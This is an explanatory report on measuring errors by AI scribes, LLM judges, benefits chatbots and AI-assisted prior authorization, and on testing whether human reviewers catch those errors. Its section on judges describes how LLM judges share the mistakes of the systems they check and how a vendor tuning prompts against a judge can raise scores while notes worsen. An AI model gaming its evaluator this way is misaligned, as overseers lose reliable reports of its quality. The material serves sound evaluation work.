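Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing one open question with many closed ones. Their pipeline first lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then records whether each fact appears in the note. If a critical fact is absent, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact.

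The last step matters because the pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, and one missing fact barely changes the share of facts present. On one set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cut-off on the share of facts present caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

The researchers also tested a cheaper version that uses a single prompt to have the model list the facts and check them all, with room for extended reasoning. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, so a clinician has to find the missing fact.

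They then ran both methods and the best ordinary judge on 261 real notes from the three commercial scribes. Their earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Real notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Real notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
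| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, stricter cut-off | not applicable | not applicable | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Both methods caught more omissions in the real notes, but they also flagged many more notes with no confirmed error. Some of these flags were probably correct, because real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did and the audit used a strict rule for confirming errors. After the researchers reset its cut-off, the single prompt caught slightly more omissions than the ordinary judge, with about half the false alarms. A clinic would have to set its own cut-off using notes its clinicians had checked, because a vendor's figure from test notes may not apply.

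The pipeline flagged 45 real notes that had a confirmed omission. In 34 of them, the flag described the same missing fact as the audit, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

Even the better of the two methods missed almost two thirds of the omissions in the test notes. Both did especially badly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. A doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing, for example, could miss an allergy recorded elsewhere in the note.

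The pipeline was also worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, with a score of 0.66, since an invented sentence doesn't remove any of the facts on its list. A hospital that uses it would need a separate check for unsupported statements. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also uses a panel of several LLMs to judge whether clinical summaries contain listed facts, and reports that the panel can reliably reproduce experts' judgements. Such a panel would not detect the omission of a fact that nobody had listed.

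### What a judge's flags mean

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes, 120 of which contain a fabrication. An LLM judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks all 1,000.

| | Fabrication | No fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 88 | 184 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 792 | 816 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 184 notes, of which 96 are flawed. A clinician who reads only the flagged notes will find that about half are fine and will not see the 24 flawed notes the judge missed. The share of notes flagged, 18.4%, overstates the true rate of 12%. If the clinic knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share flagged and dividing the result by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate: (0.184 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.12.

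To learn those error rates, clinicians also have to read a random sample of unflagged notes. A sample of 100 from the 816 would contain about three fabrications, which suggests 24 misses in all. But finding three in 100 is consistent with anything from about 5 to 70 misses, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 58% or as high as 95%. The clinic would need to combine samples from several months to get a useful estimate.

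The correction also fails if the judge changes. Suppose an update lowers the judge's specificity from 90% to 85% while the scribe stays the same. The judge now flags 228 notes, and the old formula gives a fabrication rate of 18%, so the clinic would think its scribe had become much worse.

### When the judge changes or shares the scribe's mistakes

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive models from two families, one in order of size and the other in order of release. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear improvement, and both involved replacing the smallest model. The tests used general text, so results for clinical notes could differ. Even so, a hospital should not assume that an updated judge's error rates will be the same as the old one's or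 lower. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend locking the judge's whole configuration before testing it, including the model version, instructions, example answers and settings. They count any change to the underlying model as a new judge, even if the product's name stays the same.

Asking the same judge several times does little to correct its mistakes, because it tends to repeat them. Yang and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from five attempts raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

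A judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In the VeriFact preprint, one language model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. A model that wrongly expands "MS" as multiple sclerosis when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a heart valve problem, could easily accept the same mistake when judging. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google employees, recommends a judge from a different model family. This probably helps, but different models can still share errors. Gershon and colleagues (2026), cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, tested judges on a decision-support system for children's medicine. The judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models did no better than the best single judge. When asked for a pass or fail, the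 judges passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Vendors can make a shared weakness worse by using the judge to improve the scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up advice, the note can still get a good score. A vendor that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may then choose a prompt that omits such advice more often, which would raise the scores while making the notes worse.

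Two checks together can expose these problems. In the first, the hospital keeps a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled and regularly runs the judge on them. The notes never change, so a clear shift in the verdicts means the judge has changed. A few differences are normal, since the judges in Fox and colleagues' main test gave the same verdict on the same note only about 93% of the time. In the second, clinicians review a fresh random sample of notes, both flagged and unflagged, without knowing the judge's verdicts. The second check is necessary because a judge can keep performing well on old cases while missing a new kind of error.

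| Fixed notes | Fresh notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts shift | Any result | The judge has changed |
| Verdicts stay the same | Clinicians and the judge both find more errors | The scribe has got worse, or the visits have become harder to record |
| Verdicts stay the same | Clinicians find more errors but the judge does not | The notes contain errors that the judge cannot detect |

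The table is only a starting point, because more than one thing can change at once. For instance, if the verdicts on the fixed notes shift, the scribe may have changed too. The clinicians' findings on fresh notes are then the better guide to the scribe's quality.

Clinicians' judgements also vary. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. In an audit of 124 urology consultations cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, three urologists often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so its measured accuracy depended on which urologist provided the reference standard. Several clinicians should therefore label the fixed notes independently and settle their differences before anyone runs the judge. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, also cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, 13 did not check the judge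 against human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

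## Finding invented answers and wrong decisions in benefits and insurance administration

To check a decision about benefits or insurance, reviewers need both the programme's rules and the facts of the person's case, whereas they can check an AI scribe's note against a single conversation. Software can get either the rules or the facts wrong. A chatbot might describe a rule that does not exist, or a tool that reads payslips might pick up the wrong figure. Errors can also come from the questions an agency sends to claimants, automatic findings of fraud and AI-assisted reviews of treatment requests. Researchers have studied some of these problems far more closely than others.

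### Chatbots and document readers

Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to make it simpler to start an unemployment claim, according to Axios. There is very little published evidence on how often such tools mislead claimants. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot made caseworkers' answers more accurate, but a caseworker may notice a mistake that a claimant would not.

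Wrong answers to claimants are also hard to trace. A chatbot might tell a woman that owning a car disqualifies her from food assistance, in a state where it does not. If she then never applies, the agency has no application, denial or appeal from her, so its error statistics stay the same and the chat log is the only evidence of the mistake.

An agency can test a chatbot with questions that its policy experts have already answered. Each question needs a correct answer, the rule that supports it and a date for rechecking, because policies change. Some questions should leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as household size, to see whether the chatbot asks for it or guesses. Others should contain a false assumption. Even if the chatbot answers all 300 of 300 questions correctly, its error rate on similar questions could still be up to about 1%, and it could be higher on other kinds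 of questions. Claimants may write vaguely or describe three problems in one message, so the experts should also mark a random sample of real conversations.

Documented error rates are also scarce for AI that reads claimants' documents. The closest cases involve software that matches government records. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, cites an investigation in India, where one algorithm wrongly listed slum dwellers as car owners and another recorded several thousand living people as dead. Widows and older people lost their pensions as a result. To check a document reader, staff can copy fields by hand from a random sample of originals and compare them with the AI's output. They should concentrate on fields that affect eligibility, because a wrong digit in a monthly income matters much more than a misspelt street name.

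### Drafted questions and letters

The best evidence on AI drafting in benefits work comes from Colorado, where Stanford researchers worked with the state and the US Department of Labor to build a tool for unemployment insurance. When someone quits a job and claims benefits, an adjudicator must decide whether the reason for leaving meets the legal test. If the worker's account is vague or the employer disputes it, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The tool suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

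*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random. Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

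All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for questionnaires written with its help.

The reviewers also compared new questionnaires with the ones the state had originally sent.

| Author of the new questionnaire | Reviewers preferred the new one | Reviewers preferred the original | Comparisons |
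|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model, without human editing | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Trial adjudicators, without AI | 56% | 26% | 105 |

The second row shows that people without AI improved on the old questionnaires by about as much as people with AI did. An agency that saw only the first row would probably conclude that AI had improved its questions. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the trial adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had no backlog and a clearer screen, or taken more care because they were in a study.

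A real launch can bring similar changes. An agency may train its staff, tidy its forms and start with its most enthusiastic office, and in a before-and-after comparison the effects of all this will look like effects of the software. A recession that brings in harder claims just after the launch can also make a helpful tool look harmful. To avoid both mistakes, an agency needs a control group from the same period, such as randomly chosen cases that staff handle without the tool.

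The model's advantage over the old questionnaires is uncertain. Magesh and colleagues write that it "significantly outperformed" them, but their p-value was 0.1, so a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the reviewers had no real preference. The researchers also think the tool could help inexperienced staff during a surge in claims. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and both wrote better questionnaires with it. That makes the idea worth testing, but two people are too few to establish it. The trial had only eight adjudicators, so it could also have missed a modest benefit for everyone.

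The trial did not measure a hallucination rate, because reviewers chose which questionnaire they would rather send and did not count invented details. For example, a drafted question might ask about a manager's warning that neither side had mentioned. An agency would need to count such questions separately. There is even less evidence on AI-drafted decision letters, though a reviewer can check a letter by comparing its stated reason with the case file and the rule it cites.

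### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan wrongly accused more than 20,000 unemployment claimants of fraud through its MiDAS system. The faults Gilman describes were in the rules, the data and the agency's procedures, although people often cite the case as a warning about AI.

One of MiDAS's faults was that it averaged income over the whole quarter. For example, if a worker earned $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven, MiDAS would spread the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, at about $462 a week. The worker would then appear to have hidden income in every week of the claim.

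MiDAS then turned such discrepancies into findings of fraud. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because it searched claims from the previous six years, many of these people no longer used their accounts, and the agency did not alert them by email, letter or phone. If a claimant failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. The agency often sent the resulting letters to the wrong address, and most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Several of these details come from a court opinion that draws on the claimants' complaint, but the 93% error rate in the state Auditor General's review supports the overall account.

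The data were also poor. The state had converted old records inaccurately, and MiDAS did not take in information from recent paper documents. Few people were left to notice the problems because the agency had laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

None of these faults required a model that learned from past cases. Reading the rules or checking a few cases by hand would have revealed that MiDAS treated a failure to reply as guilt. At an error rate of 93%, a random sample of 20 findings would contain about 19 wrong ones. Standard accuracy tests for models that learn from past cases would not have revealed the problem.

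The agency also had warning signs. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year, and the state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. The agency could have used the same small sample to test whether the increase came from better software catching fraud that the old system had missed. Administrative law judges also repeatedly criticised the agency's evidence. Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, and a 2017 law required a human to take part in each finding.

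### Medicare's prior authorization pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in six states. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. In each state, one private company reviews the cases with the help of AI.

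According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and a human clinician must review every denial. The companies' pay is the most disputed part of the design. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a company earns a share of the savings from requests it denies, but loses that payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. The company receives at most one payment per patient for each service and must cover the cost of reviewing resubmissions. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a company from the pilot.

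Critics say these safeguards are too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and released the first 1,000 or so pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) concludes that the pilot has led to widespread delays and denials. EFF also points out that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%. If CMS took no further action, a company could make up for a 10% cut with about 11% more denials that are not overturned (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). This is evidence that companies have an incentive to deny care, but not that any company has acted on it.

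The evidence of delays is much stronger. Companies are supposed to decide within three days, but one request in the records went unanswered for 83. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on prior authorization when CMS wrote to it in late February. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. It had warned CMS before the launch that its software was not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

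Patients waited as a result. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. Hospitals have a financial interest in fewer reviews, but CMS's own letters describe similar problems. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the pilot, said the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

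Denials are harder to interpret. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, and notes that approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, Sutton told reporters that he expected some difference at the outset. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a higher denial rate could be appropriate.

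Denial rates will also be hard to compare over time. According to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, providers with an approval rate of at least 80% could skip review from June 2026. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 requests, 600 from doctors with a 90% approval rate and 400 from doctors with a 50% rate. It denies 60 of the first group's requests and 200 of the second's, or 26% overall. Once the first group is exempt, the denial rate rises to 50%, even if the company judges every request as before.

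Some doctors suspect that AI is inventing reasons for denials. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), republished by Local News Matters, gives two examples. An Oklahoma radiologist documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor whose patient needed a neck injection received a denial about the mid-back. Either mistake could have come from software or from a hurried human reviewer. Jeremy Friese, who runs the company handling Oklahoma's requests, said he had not heard of any hallucinations.

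To settle such a case, an investigator would need to see what the software recommended, which passages it relied on and what the human reviewer changed. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts, audit procedures and status reports, but no test results. Hanson notes that the CMS letters also do not establish that any patient lost medically necessary care.

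### Why appeals mislead

Without test results, outsiders often use appeals to estimate how many denials were wrong, but appeals provide outcomes only for the denials people contest, a problem known as selective labels. If an insurer denies 100,000 requests, 1,000 people appeal and 800 of them win, the 80% success rate doesn't show how many of the other 99,000 denials were wrong.

The insurer's error rate across the 100,000 decisions could be anywhere from 0.8% (800 errors), if the other 99,000 denials were all correct, to 99.8% (99,800 errors), if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals alone are not enough to narrow the range. Even this range assumes that every appeal reached the right result.

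Changes in the success rate of appeals can also mislead. If the insurer simplifies its appeal form, more people with weak cases may appeal, and the success rate may fall even though the original decisions are no better. If new software starts wrongly denying people who are too ill to appeal, the rate may not change.

Some wrong decisions never reach an appeal. Many of Michigan's claimants did not hear of the accusation in time to appeal. In WISeR, the formal right of appeal applies only to denied claims, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. A patient who gives up on the treatment after a denied request therefore has nothing to appeal, and the company may keep its payment for the denial.

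Complaints and appeals are still a quick way to find particular faults. After several providers complained, CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and its pattern of denials. An agency can sort complaints by denial reason, software version and case type. Ten denials in a week that cite a symptom the case file rules out would justify an immediate investigation, even though the agency could not calculate an error rate from them.

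### Deciding closed cases again

To estimate the error rate, the insurer can take a random sample of closed cases and have experienced staff decide them again. They should work from the original file, without seeing the first decision or the software's recommendation, and a third person should settle any differences.

In the example above, suppose the insurer re-decides 400 of the 99,000 denials that nobody appealed and finds that 40, or 10%, were wrong. This suggests about 9,900 errors among the 99,000. Adding the 800 successful appeals gives 10,700 errors, or 10.7% of all denials. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 8% and 14%, a narrower range than 0.8% to 99.8%.

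About four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, but a 2022 inspector general's report found that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. The figures cover different periods, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to appeal.

Experts also disagree, so two of them should decide some cases independently. If the experts differ on 8% of cases, a 10% disagreement with AI-assisted decisions may be little worse than normal. The agency also needs people who can reach a decision without the software. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

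Re-decision can fail when the file is wrong. If a document reader missed a payslip, or a drafted questionnaire left out a key question, the second adjudicator will probably repeat the first one's mistake. For part of the sample, staff should check the original documents or contact the claimant.

Many programmes already have quality-control samples that an agency could adapt. For example, state and federal teams review a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter. For SNAP, a separate federal measure covers the wrongful denials that the payment error rate omits. Magesh and colleagues cite this measure when they report that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. The measure includes procedural errors, so the figure does not mean that 44% of the households denied were eligible.

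These samples can reveal problems with AI only if the agency records which cases involved it. They may also contain too few of those cases. If a new tool handles 5% of claims, a quarterly sample of 200 will include only about ten that it handled, so the agency would need to sample the tool's claims more heavily.

Staff may use the software mainly for difficult claims, so a higher error rate in AI-assisted cases would not prove that the software was at fault. Random assignment, as in Colorado, avoids this problem. Where an agency cannot assign cases at random, reviewers can trace each wrong decision through the logs to see whether the mistake first appeared in the claimant's file, the software's output or the adjudicator's work.

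## Testing whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most organisations that use these systems assume that a person will correct a wrong output before it does harm. Doctors sign the notes that AI scribes draft, and caseworkers read a chatbot's answer before advising a client. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a typical arrangement in a study of 1,294 hospital stays. A language model drafted summaries for half of the stays, and a clinician was supposed to review and edit each draft before signing it. This review protects patients only if clinicians notice the errors, and a hospital can test how often they do.

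### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to plant errors. A hospital takes AI drafts that its staff have already checked, changes a dose in one, deletes an allergy from another, and mixes the altered drafts with unaltered ones for clinicians to review. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the clinicians correct. The testers should also count any correct statements that clinicians change to incorrect ones, because someone who rewrites everything may catch many errors while adding new ones.

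The test should resemble ordinary work. A doctor usually reviews a scribe's note after attending the visit, so the doctor should first see an actor playing a patient, and the hospital should then plant an error in the resulting draft. Doctors can know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which drafts contain errors. Most drafts should contain no errors, because doctors will probably become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic if half the drafts are flawed. The hospital should plant errors only in copies, so that none can reach a real record.

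If 20 doctors each review ten drafts, two of which contain a planted error, the test has 40 planted errors. If they catch 24, the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The range is wider if some doctors are much more careful than others, so adding doctors usually helps more than giving each doctor extra drafts.

A test will also make reviewers look better than they are if it plants only absurd errors. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* warns about mistakes in eye care that look reasonable at first glance, such as outdated advice that was once standard, or a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and should return in three months.

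The test also needs people working unaided, because a catch rate does not show whether people do better with the AI than without it. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which seventeen physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, some by editing AI drafts and others from scratch. The researchers kept the unedited drafts as a third group. Comparing the edited drafts with the documents written from scratch shows whether the tool helps, and comparing them with the unedited drafts shows whether the editing helps. Physicians with AI drafts finished each summary about a minute sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

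Human reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors in published studies, according to figures Fox and colleagues collected for their study of LLM judges. The rate depends on the task and on whether reviewers can see the source. The physicians in Biro's experiment did not have the source document and missed most of the planted errors. They did about as well as Fox and colleagues' best automatic checks for omissions, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

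### The caseworker experiment

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbot errors affect caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. Thirty-one, chosen at random, worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

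The questions came from a 770-question benchmark based on federal records of common SNAP errors, such as unreported income. GPT-4 drafted the questions, quality-control auditors from two states revised them, and at least two auditors verified each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the answer depends on the client's age and disability status. The experiment used only 89 of the 770 questions. They were deliberately hard, and guessing would have scored 20–25%.

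| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised the average score by 27 percentage points, only three more than the middle group of chatbots did. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The suggestions did not save time either. Caseworkers who received them took a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for those working unaided.

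To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the chatbot accuracy at which the benefit of correct suggestions equals the harm from wrong ones.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
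| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one removed about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time to do no harm. On hard questions, people had few points to lose, so even a poor chatbot would help. An agency should test a chatbot on routine questions as well as difficult ones, because wrong suggestions can make staff worse at work they already do well.

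Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy on easy questions as approximately two-thirds, though 75% to 30% is closer to three-fifths. Either figure is uncertain because it rests on four questions. The researchers also classified questions as easy based on the unaided group's answers. Questions that group got right partly by luck were more likely to count as easy, which would exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. For the same reason, the benefit on hard questions may be overstated.

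The caseworkers saw suggestions prepared in advance instead of using a live chatbot. The researchers generated the suggestions with two OpenAI models, and experts helped choose the most helpful correct one for each question and, where available, the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set the accuracy precisely, so the results can stay useful as models improve. But real chatbots also give vague or rambling answers, and real caseworkers have to describe the client's situation themselves. Nava, a company that helped run the study, built a chatbot that scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% when it had to answer the same kind of question in its own words.

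The caseworkers were also asked to avoid outside tools, so they could not check a doubtful suggestion against the policy manual. The experiment therefore measures how well people recognise a wrong answer from what they already know. Staff who can look up the rule might catch more errors if they have time and suspect a mistake.

### Trusting too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. The caseworkers did both. Across the 35 questions, they were wrong 27% of the time even when the chatbot's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, they were wrong about 81% of the time, but people without suggestions also got 62% of the same questions wrong. Only the difference, about 20 percentage points, is evidence that the suggestions caused harm. Without the unaided group for comparison, evaluators would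 have attributed the full 81% to the chatbot.

These problems need different remedies, because a warning that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more correct ones. People need a way to tell the two apart, and the caseworkers had little ability to do so. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

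Gosciak and colleagues consider under-reliance the bigger problem as chatbots improve. That is reasonable for difficult benefits questions, where caseworkers often do not know the answer. It is less convincing for clinical notes, because a doctor who accepts a wrong dose may injure a patient, while needlessly rewriting a correct sentence takes only a few seconds.

Under-reliance can also mean not opening the tool at all. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Low use limits the harm from wrong answers, but it also means that gains from an experiment where everyone sees every suggestion may not appear in practice.

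### What doctors missed in discharge summaries

Instead of planting errors, researchers can track whether reviewers catch the ones a system makes by itself. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint on a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either built from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts, and compared the drafts with the final versions to see which errors the doctors had corrected.

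Doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). For example, a model might expand "RA" as "rheumatoid arthritis" when the doctor meant that the child was breathing "room air", without extra oxygen. The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to explain by chance if the errors were independent. That conclusion could be less certain if the same misread abbreviation kept recurring.

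The combined catch rate, 24 of 44 (55%), would not show this difference. A hospital that saw only that figure might tell doctors to read more carefully. With the breakdown, it could instead stop the model from expanding abbreviations, or have the model show the original abbreviation beside each expansion.

Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the assessors rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the severity of the missed errors, but a trial this small could easily fail to include a rare, dangerous one. The trial also took place in a single department, and the researchers could count only the errors they found. If they and the doctors overlooked the same errors, the true catch rate was lower than the measured rate.

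### Why a signature does not show that anyone checked

The doctors in that trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them, but many wrong abbreviations still got through. Edits are therefore poor evidence of a thorough check.

A signature is even weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors. Fox and colleagues note that people worried about AI scribes often hear that a clinician signs every note. But a hospital where doctors read each note closely and one where they sign without reading would both report that 100% of notes were signed. A tick-box for confirming review, the kind of attestation that Ontario's Auditor General recommended, makes responsibility clearer and may remind some doctors to read the note, but it does not measure whether they did.

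It is also not enough for a human to make the final decision. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, a human chose every answer, and wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. For instance, a caseworker who reviews a fraud flag without seeing the reasons for it has very little to check.

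Software logs can provide somewhat better evidence, though they are more reliable for detecting missing review than for proving good review. A doctor who signs a two-page summary three seconds after opening it almost certainly did not read it. Opening the source record is a sign of checking, but a long delay before signing may only mean that the doctor was interrupted.

Edit counts and surveys have similar limits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes corrections to names and doses, but also paragraphs that clinicians turned into lists or moved to other sections. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, in which 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. The survey cannot show whether the 16% had better scribes, lower standards or less time.

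A tool that draws few complaints may still make many errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European hospital tested with 28 physicians and then opened to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it. Feedback fell after the pilot, and Yuksel suggests that people report less once a tool becomes routine. Users' opinions can also differ from results, as in the Colorado trial, where all eight adjudicators liked a tool that brought no clear improvement.

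### When human review helps

Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, partly, perhaps, because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence that a reader notices. Errors in LLM drafts are usually more plausible, so doctors may catch fewer of them.

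Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks. A doctor who examined the patient may know that a diagnosis is only a suspicion and change "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes and found that clinicians added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them in the passages they replaced. A caseworker may know that a client's hours changed last week. Reviewers can add less when they have only the same documents as the model and less time to read them.

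Editing can also make a good draft worse. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues) studied emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital. Notes that physicians wrote with AI drafts scored higher than notes they wrote without AI, but lower than the unedited drafts for correctness and completeness. The edited notes were more concise, so physicians may have cut details that the raters wanted but a busy colleague would not need. A hospital should still check which details were lost.

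Reviewers need time to catch errors. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A doctor with 20 visits a day would need 90 minutes, so a clinic that adds appointments as soon as it introduces a scribe may leave doctors too little time to check the drafts. Workload can also affect whether people use a tool at all. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate tool less as their shifts went on. A test with rested volunteers would miss this, so a hospital should run some of its planted-error tests late in the day.

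Interface design probably also matters, but the best design is unclear. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy beside each answer so that caseworkers can check it. They also cite evidence that citations increase people's trust, which would be harmful if people didn't read the quoted passage. Warnings have had limited success and may put people off correct answers. Confidence scores may not help much when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. An organisation can test a new design by randomly assigning reviewers to the new or old screen and giving both groups the same planted errors.

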